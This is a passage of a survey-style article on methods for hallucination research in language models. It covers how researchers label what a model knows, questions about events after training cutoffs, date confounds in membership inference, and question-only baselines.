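| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

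The three models have nearly the same totals, but they don't know the same things. Of the questions that at least one model in a pair knew, both knew about 82% in TriviaQA and 64% in Natural Questions. A single set of labels for all three models would therefore be wrong for many questions.

The small size of the uncertain group makes the sorting look cleaner than it is. Moderate randomness keeps the sampled answers close to the most probable one, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Six answers is also a small sample. If the answers were independent, a model that gave the right answer 10% of the time would still score zero out of six in 0.9⁶ = 53% of cases, and a score of zero would rule out only success rates above about 39% at the usual 5% level. "Unknown" here means that the model doesn't readily produce the answer, though it may still know it.

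Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) also varied the wording. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and degrees of randomness. They counted the knowledge as accessible if any version produced the right answer. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the questions met this criterion. For 36%, the model gave a wrong answer every time without expressing doubt, and for the other 2% it never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (κ of about 0.8).

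Further paraphrases can move a question from "unknown" to "known" but never back, so Kim and colleagues treat the number of unknowns as an upper limit. Their rule has the opposite weakness to the rule in *HACK*, because a single lucky guess can make a question "known". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right on each try has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints in the wording but not lucky guesses. Such guesses are a real concern because the median share of paraphrases that worked was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama.

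Applying a strict rule before labeling a fact "known" and searching thoroughly before labeling it "unknown" would reduce both errors, but would leave more facts uncertain. Questions with many possible answers, such as those about names and exact dates, also help because guesses are rarely right. Each fact should have its own label, because a label for a whole entity, as in Ferrando and colleagues' rule, can't show whether the model knows the particular attribute in the question.

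### Wrong answers about known facts

In the second part of *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly all six times and asked them again after a different introduction. Some introductions told the model to be accurate, and others were ordinary requests for help or gave it a persona. One was about two students cramming for a test and contained typos. The models now got 4% to 6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions. For example, Mistral had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered the Pacific after an instruction to keep its replies grounded in facts.

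They then tested their labels by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it answers. The numbers were the difference between the average activations for correct and for wrong answers, so steering added no new facts. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on known questions and 5% to 7% on unknown ones. This supports the labels, because steering should help mainly when the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. But most errors on known questions remained, so an answer that stays wrong under steering is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

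Models make some of these errors with high confidence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call these confident errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". An answer counts as one if the model consistently answers the plain question correctly but gets it wrong when the introduction is changed, with certainty above a threshold. They measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token, and put the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions were above the threshold.

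Chance doesn't explain these cases well. For Llama on TriviaQA, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, while random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by about 4%. A detector that relies on the model's uncertainty would miss many of these confident errors. A researcher who took a wrong answer, even a confident one, as a sign of missing knowledge would mislabel them.

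Models can also fail to combine facts that they can state separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built Scientist QA from the Wikipedia profiles of pairs of similar scientists. Each of its 2,925 questions gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist is meant. One of their illustrations describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. They also asked the models about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. The table gives the results at each model's lower reasoning setting.

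| Model | Wrong scientist chosen | Both separate questions right | Wrong choice when both were right | Wrong choice otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 41.3% |

Missing facts clearly matter, since every model did worse without them. Yet for all four models, more than half of the wrong choices came on questions where the model had given both facts correctly. When Hu and colleagues put the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, the error rate was at most 3.4%, and it was zero for six of the eight combinations of model and setting. So the models could usually make the comparison when they didn't have to recall the facts. (Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have flattered its score.)

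Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from strong associations between a particular scientist and a particular prize, field or institution. A preference for famous names doesn't explain them, because every model made fewer mistakes on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

They also ran six detectors without outside evidence on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to these questions. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.66 overall, and from 0.52 to 0.73 on the questions for which the model had shown that it knew both facts. A method that checked the answers against the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. Every question names two real scientists with Wikipedia pages, so unfamiliar names are probably much less of a clue here than in a set that mixes famous and invented people. The low scores don't prove that the detectors respond only to novelty, because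 even a perfect detector of missing facts would do badly on errors the model makes when it has the facts.

### Facts that sampling does not bring out

A model may even hold information about an answer that it practically never gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge by scoring candidate answers instead of waiting for the model to produce the right one. For a question *q*, with correct answers *a* and plausible wrong answers *b*, they define the model's knowledge as

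K(*q*) = the share of pairs (*a*, *b*) for which S(*q*, *a*) > S(*q*, *b*),

where S is any method of scoring an answer with the help of the model. This works much like an AUROC within a single question. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. An internal score may also use its activations, in this case through a probe trained to recognize correct answers. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which the internal score ranks answers better than the best external one.

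The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about who people married, which companies made particular products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote particular books. The candidates were 1,000 sampled answers to each question, plus the true answer if the model hadn't produced it. The internal score measured 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% more for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate although the model had never given it. A label based on either six or 1,000 sampled answers would mark these questions as unknown.

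The model may not "know" these answers in the ordinary sense. The probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions about the same four relations, and it may have learned which kinds of record label go with which kinds of musician. It could then rank the right label first by elimination, using the model's partial knowledge of the musician. The 9% result still shows that a model can hold useful information about an answer it never gives.

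Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for stored facts without using activations, so they could include closed commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words. The model had to continue the text or answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as stored if most of the model's answers to either task were right. They counted it as known if the model also correctly answered four ordinary questions without the article, two asking for the answer given the subject and two asking for the subject given the answer.

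By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when answering without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly. The strongest models stored popular and rare facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points.

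Part of the gap between storage and recall may come from the scoring rule, since a model needs to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored but all four for it to count as known. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would appear to store 99% of the facts and know 66%. Tests of the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Some facts may also be easier to infer from 100 words of context, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable ones.

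These reservations cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on the finding that matters for a test set, which is that a strong model can complete almost any Wikipedia fact in its original context. If that holds, little-viewed Wikipedia pages are a poor source of questions that the model can't answer. Obscure facts from outside Wikipedia, such as those in a parish newsletter, may be a better source.

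### Recognizing a name

*NameRank* is a score for how widely language models recognize a person or thing. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, calculated it for 4,685 entities by asking 36 models about each one. Each question gave the name and a short description, such as a job and employer. Another model judged the answers, giving credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess or derive from the description. The score is the share of the 36 models that earned credit. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, so fluent made-up biographies earned almost no credit.

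Outside measures of standing predicted the scores poorly. Citation counts explained about 22% of the variation in scores among 603 researchers. International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalists averaged 0.12, ordinary researchers 0.40 and open-source software projects 0.87. A Chinese course-review site was obscure to language models despite being widely used, scoring just 0.14. Li and Shi attribute this to people describing what the site does without writing its name.

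The choice of entity explained 56% of the variation in the judge's verdicts, and the choice of model explained 9%. Although differences between models were small overall, models disagreed most about competition winners and little-known academics, so model-specific labels are most necessary for the obscure entities that these test sets use. A NameRank score also can't replace a label for a single fact, because a model gets credit for knowing anything specific about the entity.

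Asking a model directly what it knows would take less work, but Li and Shi conclude that the three models they asked report general fame and not their own knowledge. They gave 3,350 pairs of names to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked which name in each pair the model knew more about, and built a ranking for each model from its choices. The rankings correlated at 0.53 to 0.61 with how widely the full set of models recognized the names. Among the entities that a model did know, its ranking had almost no correlation (−0.09 to 0.04) with how well it had described them. The three models' rankings agreed with one another at about 0.90.

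That conclusion holds better for degrees of knowledge than for the difference between knowing something and knowing nothing. Li and Shi scored only one description for each model and entity, and they acknowledge that the scores are poorly suited to comparing depth of knowledge across entities, so a correlation near zero partly reflects noisy measurement. When a pair combined an entity the model had recognized with one it hadn't, the model chose the recognized one in 63% to 74% of cases and the other in 9% to 14%. When the unrecognized entity was more famous, the models mostly either declined to choose or picked the one they knew. They preferred an invented name to a known one in only one of 684 pairs. A model's own report may therefore help to find unfamiliar names, but it can't show whether the model knows a particular fact.

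### How many studies check

In October 2026, Kim and colleagues also reported an audit of 91 text papers with "hallucination" in the title, published from 2021 to 2025 at five leading conferences. Forty-one of the papers tested whether errors persist when the question or instruction changes, and 50 did not. A paper that did not could still have tested the model's knowledge in another way, such as by sampling repeated answers to one fixed question.

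Testing other wordings matters most when a paper concludes that correcting the errors takes new knowledge, at least in part. By the audit's classification, 48 papers reached that conclusion, and only 7 of them had tested other wordings, compared with 34 of the 43 papers that reduced errors without new knowledge. The difference partly reflects the kinds of papers in each group. The 48 include many benchmarks and studies of summarization, and the audit counted papers to which the test doesn't apply as "not tested". *HalluLens*, for example, is one of the 50 papers counted that way, but no rewording could produce a correct description of its invented animals.

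Kim and colleagues also asked 24 first authors of hallucination papers which distinctions matter most in classifying these errors. The most common choice, picked by 19 of them, was whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but misapplies it.

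## Questions about events after training

A model can't have learned about an event from its training data if the event happened after the developer stopped collecting that data, whereas an obscure fact may always turn out to have been included. Questions about such events are also natural, since they concern real people and institutions and users ask them every day. In many of them, the subject is familiar to the model but the answer is missing from its training data. A researcher who knows the training cutoff seems able to label reliably which answers the model lacks without having to test it.

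The wording of a question often reveals its date, so a detector may only be distinguishing old questions from new ones. The label "unknown to the model" can also be wrong, because models learn about some events that happened after their official cutoff and can guess others.

A careful set of questions takes a lot of work to build. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by topic within each day, and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions. They then checked the drafts by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week. One question that met their criteria was who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected drafts that a model could answer without the news story, such as one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. They also rejected a question about which horse won the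 2021 Grand National, because it came from an article published a year after the race.

### What the wording gives away

Suppose a model's training data ends in April 2026, and a researcher asks it two questions about the same annual prize:

- Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2025?
- Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2026?

The Swedish Academy announces the prize each October, so the training data very probably contains the first answer and can't contain the second. Both questions ask about the same famous prize, and neither contains an odd string. They are much better matched than "France" and "Eprurg", but the year still distinguishes them. A rule that flags any question containing "2026" would score an AUROC of 1.0 on a thousand such pairs without any access to the model.

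Removing the year from the question causes other problems. A model asked for the "most recent" winner will probably name the 2025 laureate, and whether that is wrong depends on when it is asked. If the model is given the 2026 laureate's name and asked for their birthplace, the name may be unfamiliar, and the birthplace may already be in the training data.

A better approach is to keep the years in the questions but choose questions so that the year doesn't predict whether the model knows the answer. A model can know in advance which city will host the 2028 Summer Olympics, or the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2027. Pęzik and colleagues had good reason to reject questions about scheduled events, which can't be used to find a model's cutoff, but these questions are useful for testing a detector. If half of the known items mention a year after the cutoff, the date rule flags all the unknown items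 and half the known ones, so its AUROC falls to (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. If half of the unknown items also concern missing facts from earlier years, it falls to 0.5.

A model that has information about its own cutoff can reasonably decline a question about a later year, but only if the date is visible. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per deciliter in factory workers called for intervention. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, after the model's apparent cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective thresholds and gave no sign of uncertainty.

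Models are also unreliable about their own training cutoffs. xAI's Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, although its accuracy on news questions stayed high for events up to late 2024. A model that declined questions about anything after such a date would fail to answer questions about a year of events it knew about.

### Evidence from membership inference

The most direct evidence on the date problem comes from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Testing such a method requires some texts that were in the data ("members") and some that were not ("non-members"). Researchers often use older texts as members and texts from after the cutoff as non-members, the same design as a set of post-cutoff questions.

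Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers for eight published test sets that did not use the model. Some relied on dates in the text, and others on particular words or short sequences. The table compares them with the best published methods that did use the model. "Members found" is the share of members a method identified while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members (5% for WikiMIA).

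| Test set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best method using the model | Classifier without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and from 2023 on | Members found | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books GPT-3 had memorized and books first published from 2023 on | AUROC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 and after August 2023 | AUROC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
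| Temporal arXiv | Research papers from before July 2020 and from August 2020 | AUROC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from before March 2023 and from March 2023 | Members found | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against one month | Papers from February and March 2023 | Members found | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions in English and captions translated into English | Members found | 2.5% | 8.9% |
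| Gutenberg | Old books added to a website before and after February 2019 | Members found | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text fell before 2023 found 52.3% of the members (texts in the training data), more than the best published method. In the comparison between one month's papers and all earlier ones, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. This found 10.6% of the members with no false alarms.

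On three of the sets, the classifiers beat the published methods by less than one percentage point. Even a tie would undermine the test, because if a classifier can reach the same score without using the model, the score is no evidence that a method has extracted anything from the model. But this doesn't prove that the published methods relied on dates.

Choosing groups closer together in time helped only partly. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released in March, or a formatting term used for a conference with a deadline that month. In the Gutenberg set, the two groups of books had similar original publication dates, but the website had changed the ending of its links from ".htm" to ".html" between the two collections. A researcher checking the set for differences in subject or style could easily miss this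 change.

These texts range from captions to whole papers, and a one-line question has fewer words to exploit. But a question about a recent event often states the year. Trying to predict a model's errors from the question text alone would show how far a particular hallucination test set has the same flaw.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that a valid comparison group is often unobtainable. For example, a newspaper that wants to prove a company trained its model on a certain article has to show that the model's behavior on the article would be very unlikely if the article had been left out. Observing this directly would require retraining the model without the article, which outsiders can't do and which would be extremely expensive even for the company.

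The substitutes all have weaknesses. Later articles differ in topic and vocabulary. Articles from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but the company may have last collected that newspaper's articles a year before the cutoff, in which case neither group was in the data. The newspaper could also compare the published article with unpublished drafts of it, but publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text with the name Leo Osborne, because it would have learned about Harry Potter from reviews and encyclopedias.

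Random assignment avoids these problems. A newspaper could hide a meaningless code in each article, picking it at random from a large set of possible codes. If the model never trained on the code, the chance that the real one ranks among the *k* most probable of *N* possible codes is at most *k*/*N*. With 1,000 possible codes, a place in the top ten would happen by luck at most 1% of the time. (Zhang and colleagues also accept certain watermarks, and long passages that a model reproduces word for word, as sound evidence.)

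Testing with questions about events after the training cutoff raises a similar difficulty. Ideally, researchers would ask a model about the 2026 prize, then ask it the same question after training that included the result. Those who control the training data can approximate this by randomly choosing which facts to include. Others have to compare different questions, which will differ in more than whether the model learned the answer.

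Das and colleagues recommend testing membership inference on models whose developers split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of cutoffs, addresses a different weakness, that later questions may simply be harder. It puts the same dated questions to current models and to four older Qwen2.5 models released before the period the questions cover. Between the first and last four months, accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 3.9 points for the older models, so harder questions explain little of Astra's drop. This control makes the measured cutoff more credible, but it doesn't stop a detector from using the date in a question.

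### Events the model may know about

A model's knowledge rarely ends sharply at one date, though developers usually publish a single cutoff. Anthropic gives two dates for some of its models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only through January 2025. A tester can't safely assume that the model knows about events from the six months in between, or that it doesn't.

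Li and colleagues measured cutoffs with 9,000 questions about Chinese and American finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. They fitted a curve that declines from a high level to a low level to each model's monthly accuracy, and called the first month at the low level the boundary. The last column shows the range of the middle 90% of boundaries when they repeated the procedure on resampled questions.

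| Model | Official knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary | Range under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

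The April date in the first row comes from OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*. Since the boundary is the first month at the low level, Astra's knowledge of finance seems to extend about a month past that date, and Sol's perhaps three months past its own. The figure for Sol is much less certain, because its boundary fell in June in only a third of the resampled runs. Haiku 5.5's official date matches its boundary, but its accuracy had been falling since October 2025, so its knowledge of the eight months or so before the boundary would cover some events and not others.

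Training after the main phase can make the cutoff date even less certain. Based on OpenAI's disclosures, some of Astra's training data could date from as late as August 6, 2026. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI had already acknowledged that both the main phase and later tuning of GPT-4 might have included data from after the official cutoff.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model's knowledge of a source can be older than its cutoff suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and checked which versions a model assigned the highest probability. The RedPajama models assigned it to versions from around 2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to old copies of pages in newer web crawls and to near-duplicates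 that developers had failed to remove. An event from shortly before a cutoff is therefore an unsafe choice for a "known" item.

Pęzik and colleagues looked for sudden drops in accuracy and often found more than one in the same model. Claude Sonnet 4's average score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that drops like the first mark different stages of training. But 13 of their 35 models, from nine developers, show a drop in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the web data that many developers share may contain less about later events. Their method can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no control like the older models in FinCutBench.

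Refusals are an unreliable guide to the cutoff as well. After the last drop in accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions and Gemma 3 4B refused 13%, though both models got very few right. GPT-6 Astra shows the reverse problem. Asked about facts from January to September 2026 and required to choose an option, it was right 53.8% of the time. If it either knew an answer or guessed evenly among four options, the share *k* that it knew satisfies

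*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4 = 0.538,

so *k* is about 38%. When Li and colleagues allowed it to answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and it gave a correct answer to only 3.5% of the questions. The 38% is a rough figure, because a model can rule out some options without knowing the answer, and four of the nine months fall before the official cutoff. Even so, many of the refusals must have concerned facts that the model could pick out when it had to. Counting every refusal as a correctly recognized gap in knowledge would be a serious mistake here.

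Models can also guess what happened. Pęzik and colleagues point out that a model has an even chance of guessing who won a tennis semifinal between two named players. Models can guess numbers too if the grading is lenient. Li and colleagues gave models only the name of a large American company and a quarter, asked for the earnings per share, and accepted answers within 5 cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 87% of questions about results announced before its accuracy began to decline, and 31% of those about results announced after its boundary. It probably extrapolated the later results from earlier quarters, although it may have learned a few of them.

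### EHQ-3000

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of post-cutoff questions with the other kinds. Its test set, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions in each of four categories. The main analysis covers fourteen models. A fifteenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished the test but was excluded because its provider had cut off about a third of its answers mid-sentence.

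| Category | What the questions ask about | Unqualified correct answers | Correlation with scores on post-cutoff events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | People, places, organizations, concepts and works that do not exist | 0% by design | 0.95 |
| Post-cutoff | Politics, science and technology, sports, economics and world events | 4.8% | – |
| Obscure but true | Little-known facts with a published source | 23.6% | 0.82 |
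| Withheld from a document | A detail blacked out of a supplied text | 0% by design | −0.21 |

The composite score, the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, gives 30% weight to the share of answers that decline or hedge, 45% to the share that avoid an unqualified false statement, and 25% to how closely stated confidence matches accuracy on unqualified answers. Scores ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet.

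The models' average score was highest on the withheld details (0.679), with individual scores from 0.379 to 0.764. It was lowest on obscure facts (0.395), and the averages for post-cutoff events and fabricated things fell in between. Scores varied most between models on fabricated things, from 0.106 to 0.932.

The correlation of 0.95 means that models that handled invented things well also handled later events well. As with PhantomBench's correlation between invented and rare concepts, this could be because the models recognize when they lack knowledge or because they readily decline whatever looks new. The set has no matching questions about real entities or about events before the cutoff to separate these explanations, and Şenol and colleagues call for such controls.

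They did build a control for the withheld details, by restoring the missing text and asking again. Across 3,624 pairs of questions and models, the models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the detail was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% when it was present. Since the two versions of each document are otherwise the same, this is good evidence that the models responded to the missing detail. But the control only tests information missing from a page, and with only 14 models, the correlations with the other categories are too uncertain to show whether they depend on the same ability.

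Şenol and colleagues say that their category of obscure questions denotes "expected low accessibility rather than guaranteed ignorance". The results support this, since nearly a quarter of the answers were both unqualified and correct. However, the score treats every question in the category as one the model should be cautious about. Leaving confidence aside, declining earns 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75, a correct unqualified answer earns 0.45, and a wrong one earns 0. A model that knows the answer to an obscure question therefore scores lower if it gives that answer without qualification than if it declines. The low average in this category may partly reflect knowledge, not just overconfidence.

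The models answered 4.8% of the post-cutoff questions correctly. Lucky guesses probably account for much of this, because all the events came after the latest cutoff recorded for any model in the group. Using the latest cutoff also puts the events much further past the older models' cutoffs, so the questions probably contain more names and topics that are new to those models. Şenol and colleagues compared four pairs of older and newer models, and the newer model scored higher in every pair, by 0.052 on average. This gain is hard to interpret because the events were closer to the newer models' cutoffs.

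The absolute scores also need some caution because fixed rules sorted the answers. Two people independently checked a sample of 560 answers. They agreed closely with each other (κ of 0.91), but the rules' labels agreed only moderately with the final human labels (0.41). In the sample, the rules' estimate of how often models declined or hedged was about 14 percentage points too low. The ranking of the models was more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between scores from the rules and scores from the human labels.

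### Why the sets expire

A question about events after one model's training cutoff may be answerable by a model trained on later data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists a training data cutoff of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7. The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature was announced in October 2025, after the cutoff for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 probably knows the answer. A researcher who reused the "unknown" labels from Opus 4.6 to test Opus 4.7 would mistake correct answers for failures to recognize ignorance.

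Replacing the questions keeps the labels current but makes scores harder to compare, because each new batch covers different events and may be easier or harder. To limit this, FinCutBench adds 200 questions a month in fixed proportions, and Şenol and colleagues recommend numbered releases. Researchers also have little time to collect questions for a new model. Claude Haiku 5.5 came out in October 2026 with a June boundary, so Li and colleagues had only three full months of later market data to test it on.

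A later model may be able to answer a question about an event that happened after an earlier model's training, so researchers can compare the two models on the same question. A question about an event in late 2025 has the same wording, names and date whether a researcher puts it to Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, so a classifier that reads only the question cannot tell which model lacks the answer. The two models may differ in other ways, such as how readily they decline to answer, so the researcher would also need questions that both can answer and questions that neither can.

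## Predicting errors from the question alone

A classifier with no access to a language model can often predict which questions the model will get wrong. It needs only the text of earlier questions and a record of which ones the model answered correctly. If such a classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.75 on a test set, a detector's AUROC of 0.80 on the same set is much weaker evidence than it would otherwise be that the detector responds to what the model knows. Das and colleagues used such classifiers to check membership inference. In hallucination research, the corresponding check is a question-only baseline.

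### Questions that nobody can answer

In some test sets, the wording of a question fully determines its label. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced SelfAware, an early test of self-knowledge. Yin and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate questions from websites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. These include questions about taste, philosophy, the future, and matters on which scientists disagree, as well as questions that depend on too many variables. They added 2,337 answerable questions from existing sets, choosing the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones. They tested 20 models and found them much worse than people at recognizing the limits of their knowledge.

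Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object that SelfAware tests reading comprehension. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable, and the label is the same for a model with 1 billion parameters, a model with 70 billion or a person, regardless of how much each knows about mountains.

The objection is sound. SelfAware tests whether a model notices that a question has no factual answer. That is useful, but it doesn't test ignorance of facts, because no amount of extra training data would supply the missing answer. For the answerable questions, Yin and colleagues inferred that models know the answers because Wikipedia contains them, but Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall Wikipedia facts they have stored.

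Researchers still use the set. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes it as a benchmark of self-knowledge but reports only how often models refuse the unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

### Subtracting the baseline

Most hallucination test sets do take their labels from a particular model's answers, so the question alone can't settle them. Seo and colleagues designed the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) to estimate how far the question nevertheless predicts them. The procedure has four steps:

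1. LLaMA-3-8B answers each question, and the researchers mark the answer right or wrong.
2. They record LLaMA's activations just before the answer begins and train a probe, a small neural network, to predict from them whether the answer will be right.
3. They give the same questions to a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its general meaning. The encoder has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA. A second small network learns to predict LLaMA's correctness from the encoder's output.
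4. They subtract the second network's score from the probe's.

Write *s* for LLaMA's activations, *s*′ for the encoder's output, φ and φ′ for the two trained networks, and *A* for a measure such as AUROC. Then

AQE = *A*(φ′(*s*′)), and self-awareness ≈ *A*(φ(*s*)) − *A*(φ′(*s*′)).

The idea is that LLaMA's activations mix information about the question, such as its topic, with information about LLaMA, such as whether it has stored the answer. The encoder can represent the topic, but it is too small to store many facts and has no connection to LLaMA. The encoder's score should therefore estimate how much of the probe's score comes from information about the question.

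### Three shortcuts

Seo and colleagues describe three main ways a question can reveal its label. One is faulty labeling. ParaRel, a set of about 25,000 short factual prompts, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If LLaMA answers "mathematics", its answer is marked wrong. A classifier can then learn that answers to questions about fields of work tend to be marked wrong, which has nothing to do with what LLaMA knows about Bernoulli.

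Faulty labels are common enough to matter. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had people judge 900 answers that three models gave to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, and compared these judgments with automatic labels. The researchers distinguish two standards for calling an answer a hallucination. The stricter one counts any answer containing a claim that the reference answer doesn't support. The other counts only answers containing a claim that contradicts the reference or is specific and false.

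A correct answer that adds a true detail fails the strict standard even though it contains no factual error. Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic labelers often apply the strict standard even when researchers want to measure factual errors. Two human labelers agreed well with each other (κ of 0.81), but every automatic method agreed substantially less with the human labels. If some kinds of question tend to get longer answers, these labeling errors will be more common for those kinds, and a classifier that sees only the question can learn to predict them.

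A second shortcut is the subject domain. Suppose a model gets 90% of science questions right and 10% of history questions, and a test set has equal numbers of each. A classifier that recognizes only the domain will score an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot pick out the history questions that the model can answer.

The type of question also helps predict errors, because a model that guesses will get about half of yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones. On Mintaka, a set of questions written by crowdworkers, LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions and 40% of those asking for a number.

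### The probe's margin

The question-only baseline scored 0.826 on ParaRel, 0.667 on Mintaka, and about 0.7 on each of four other sets. Seo and colleagues then changed some of the sets to weaken the shortcuts. They tested ParaRel probes on 16 domains absent from the training questions, removed yes-or-no and number questions from Mintaka, and removed questions comparing two things from HotpotQA. In their own set, Explain, the model explains a named person, place or work, and another language model checks the answer for factual errors. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, with margins calculated before rounding.

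| Test set | Version | Question-only baseline | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Original | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | Separate domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | Original | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 |
| Mintaka | No yes-or-no or number questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 0.116 |
| Mintaka | Same, with separate domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
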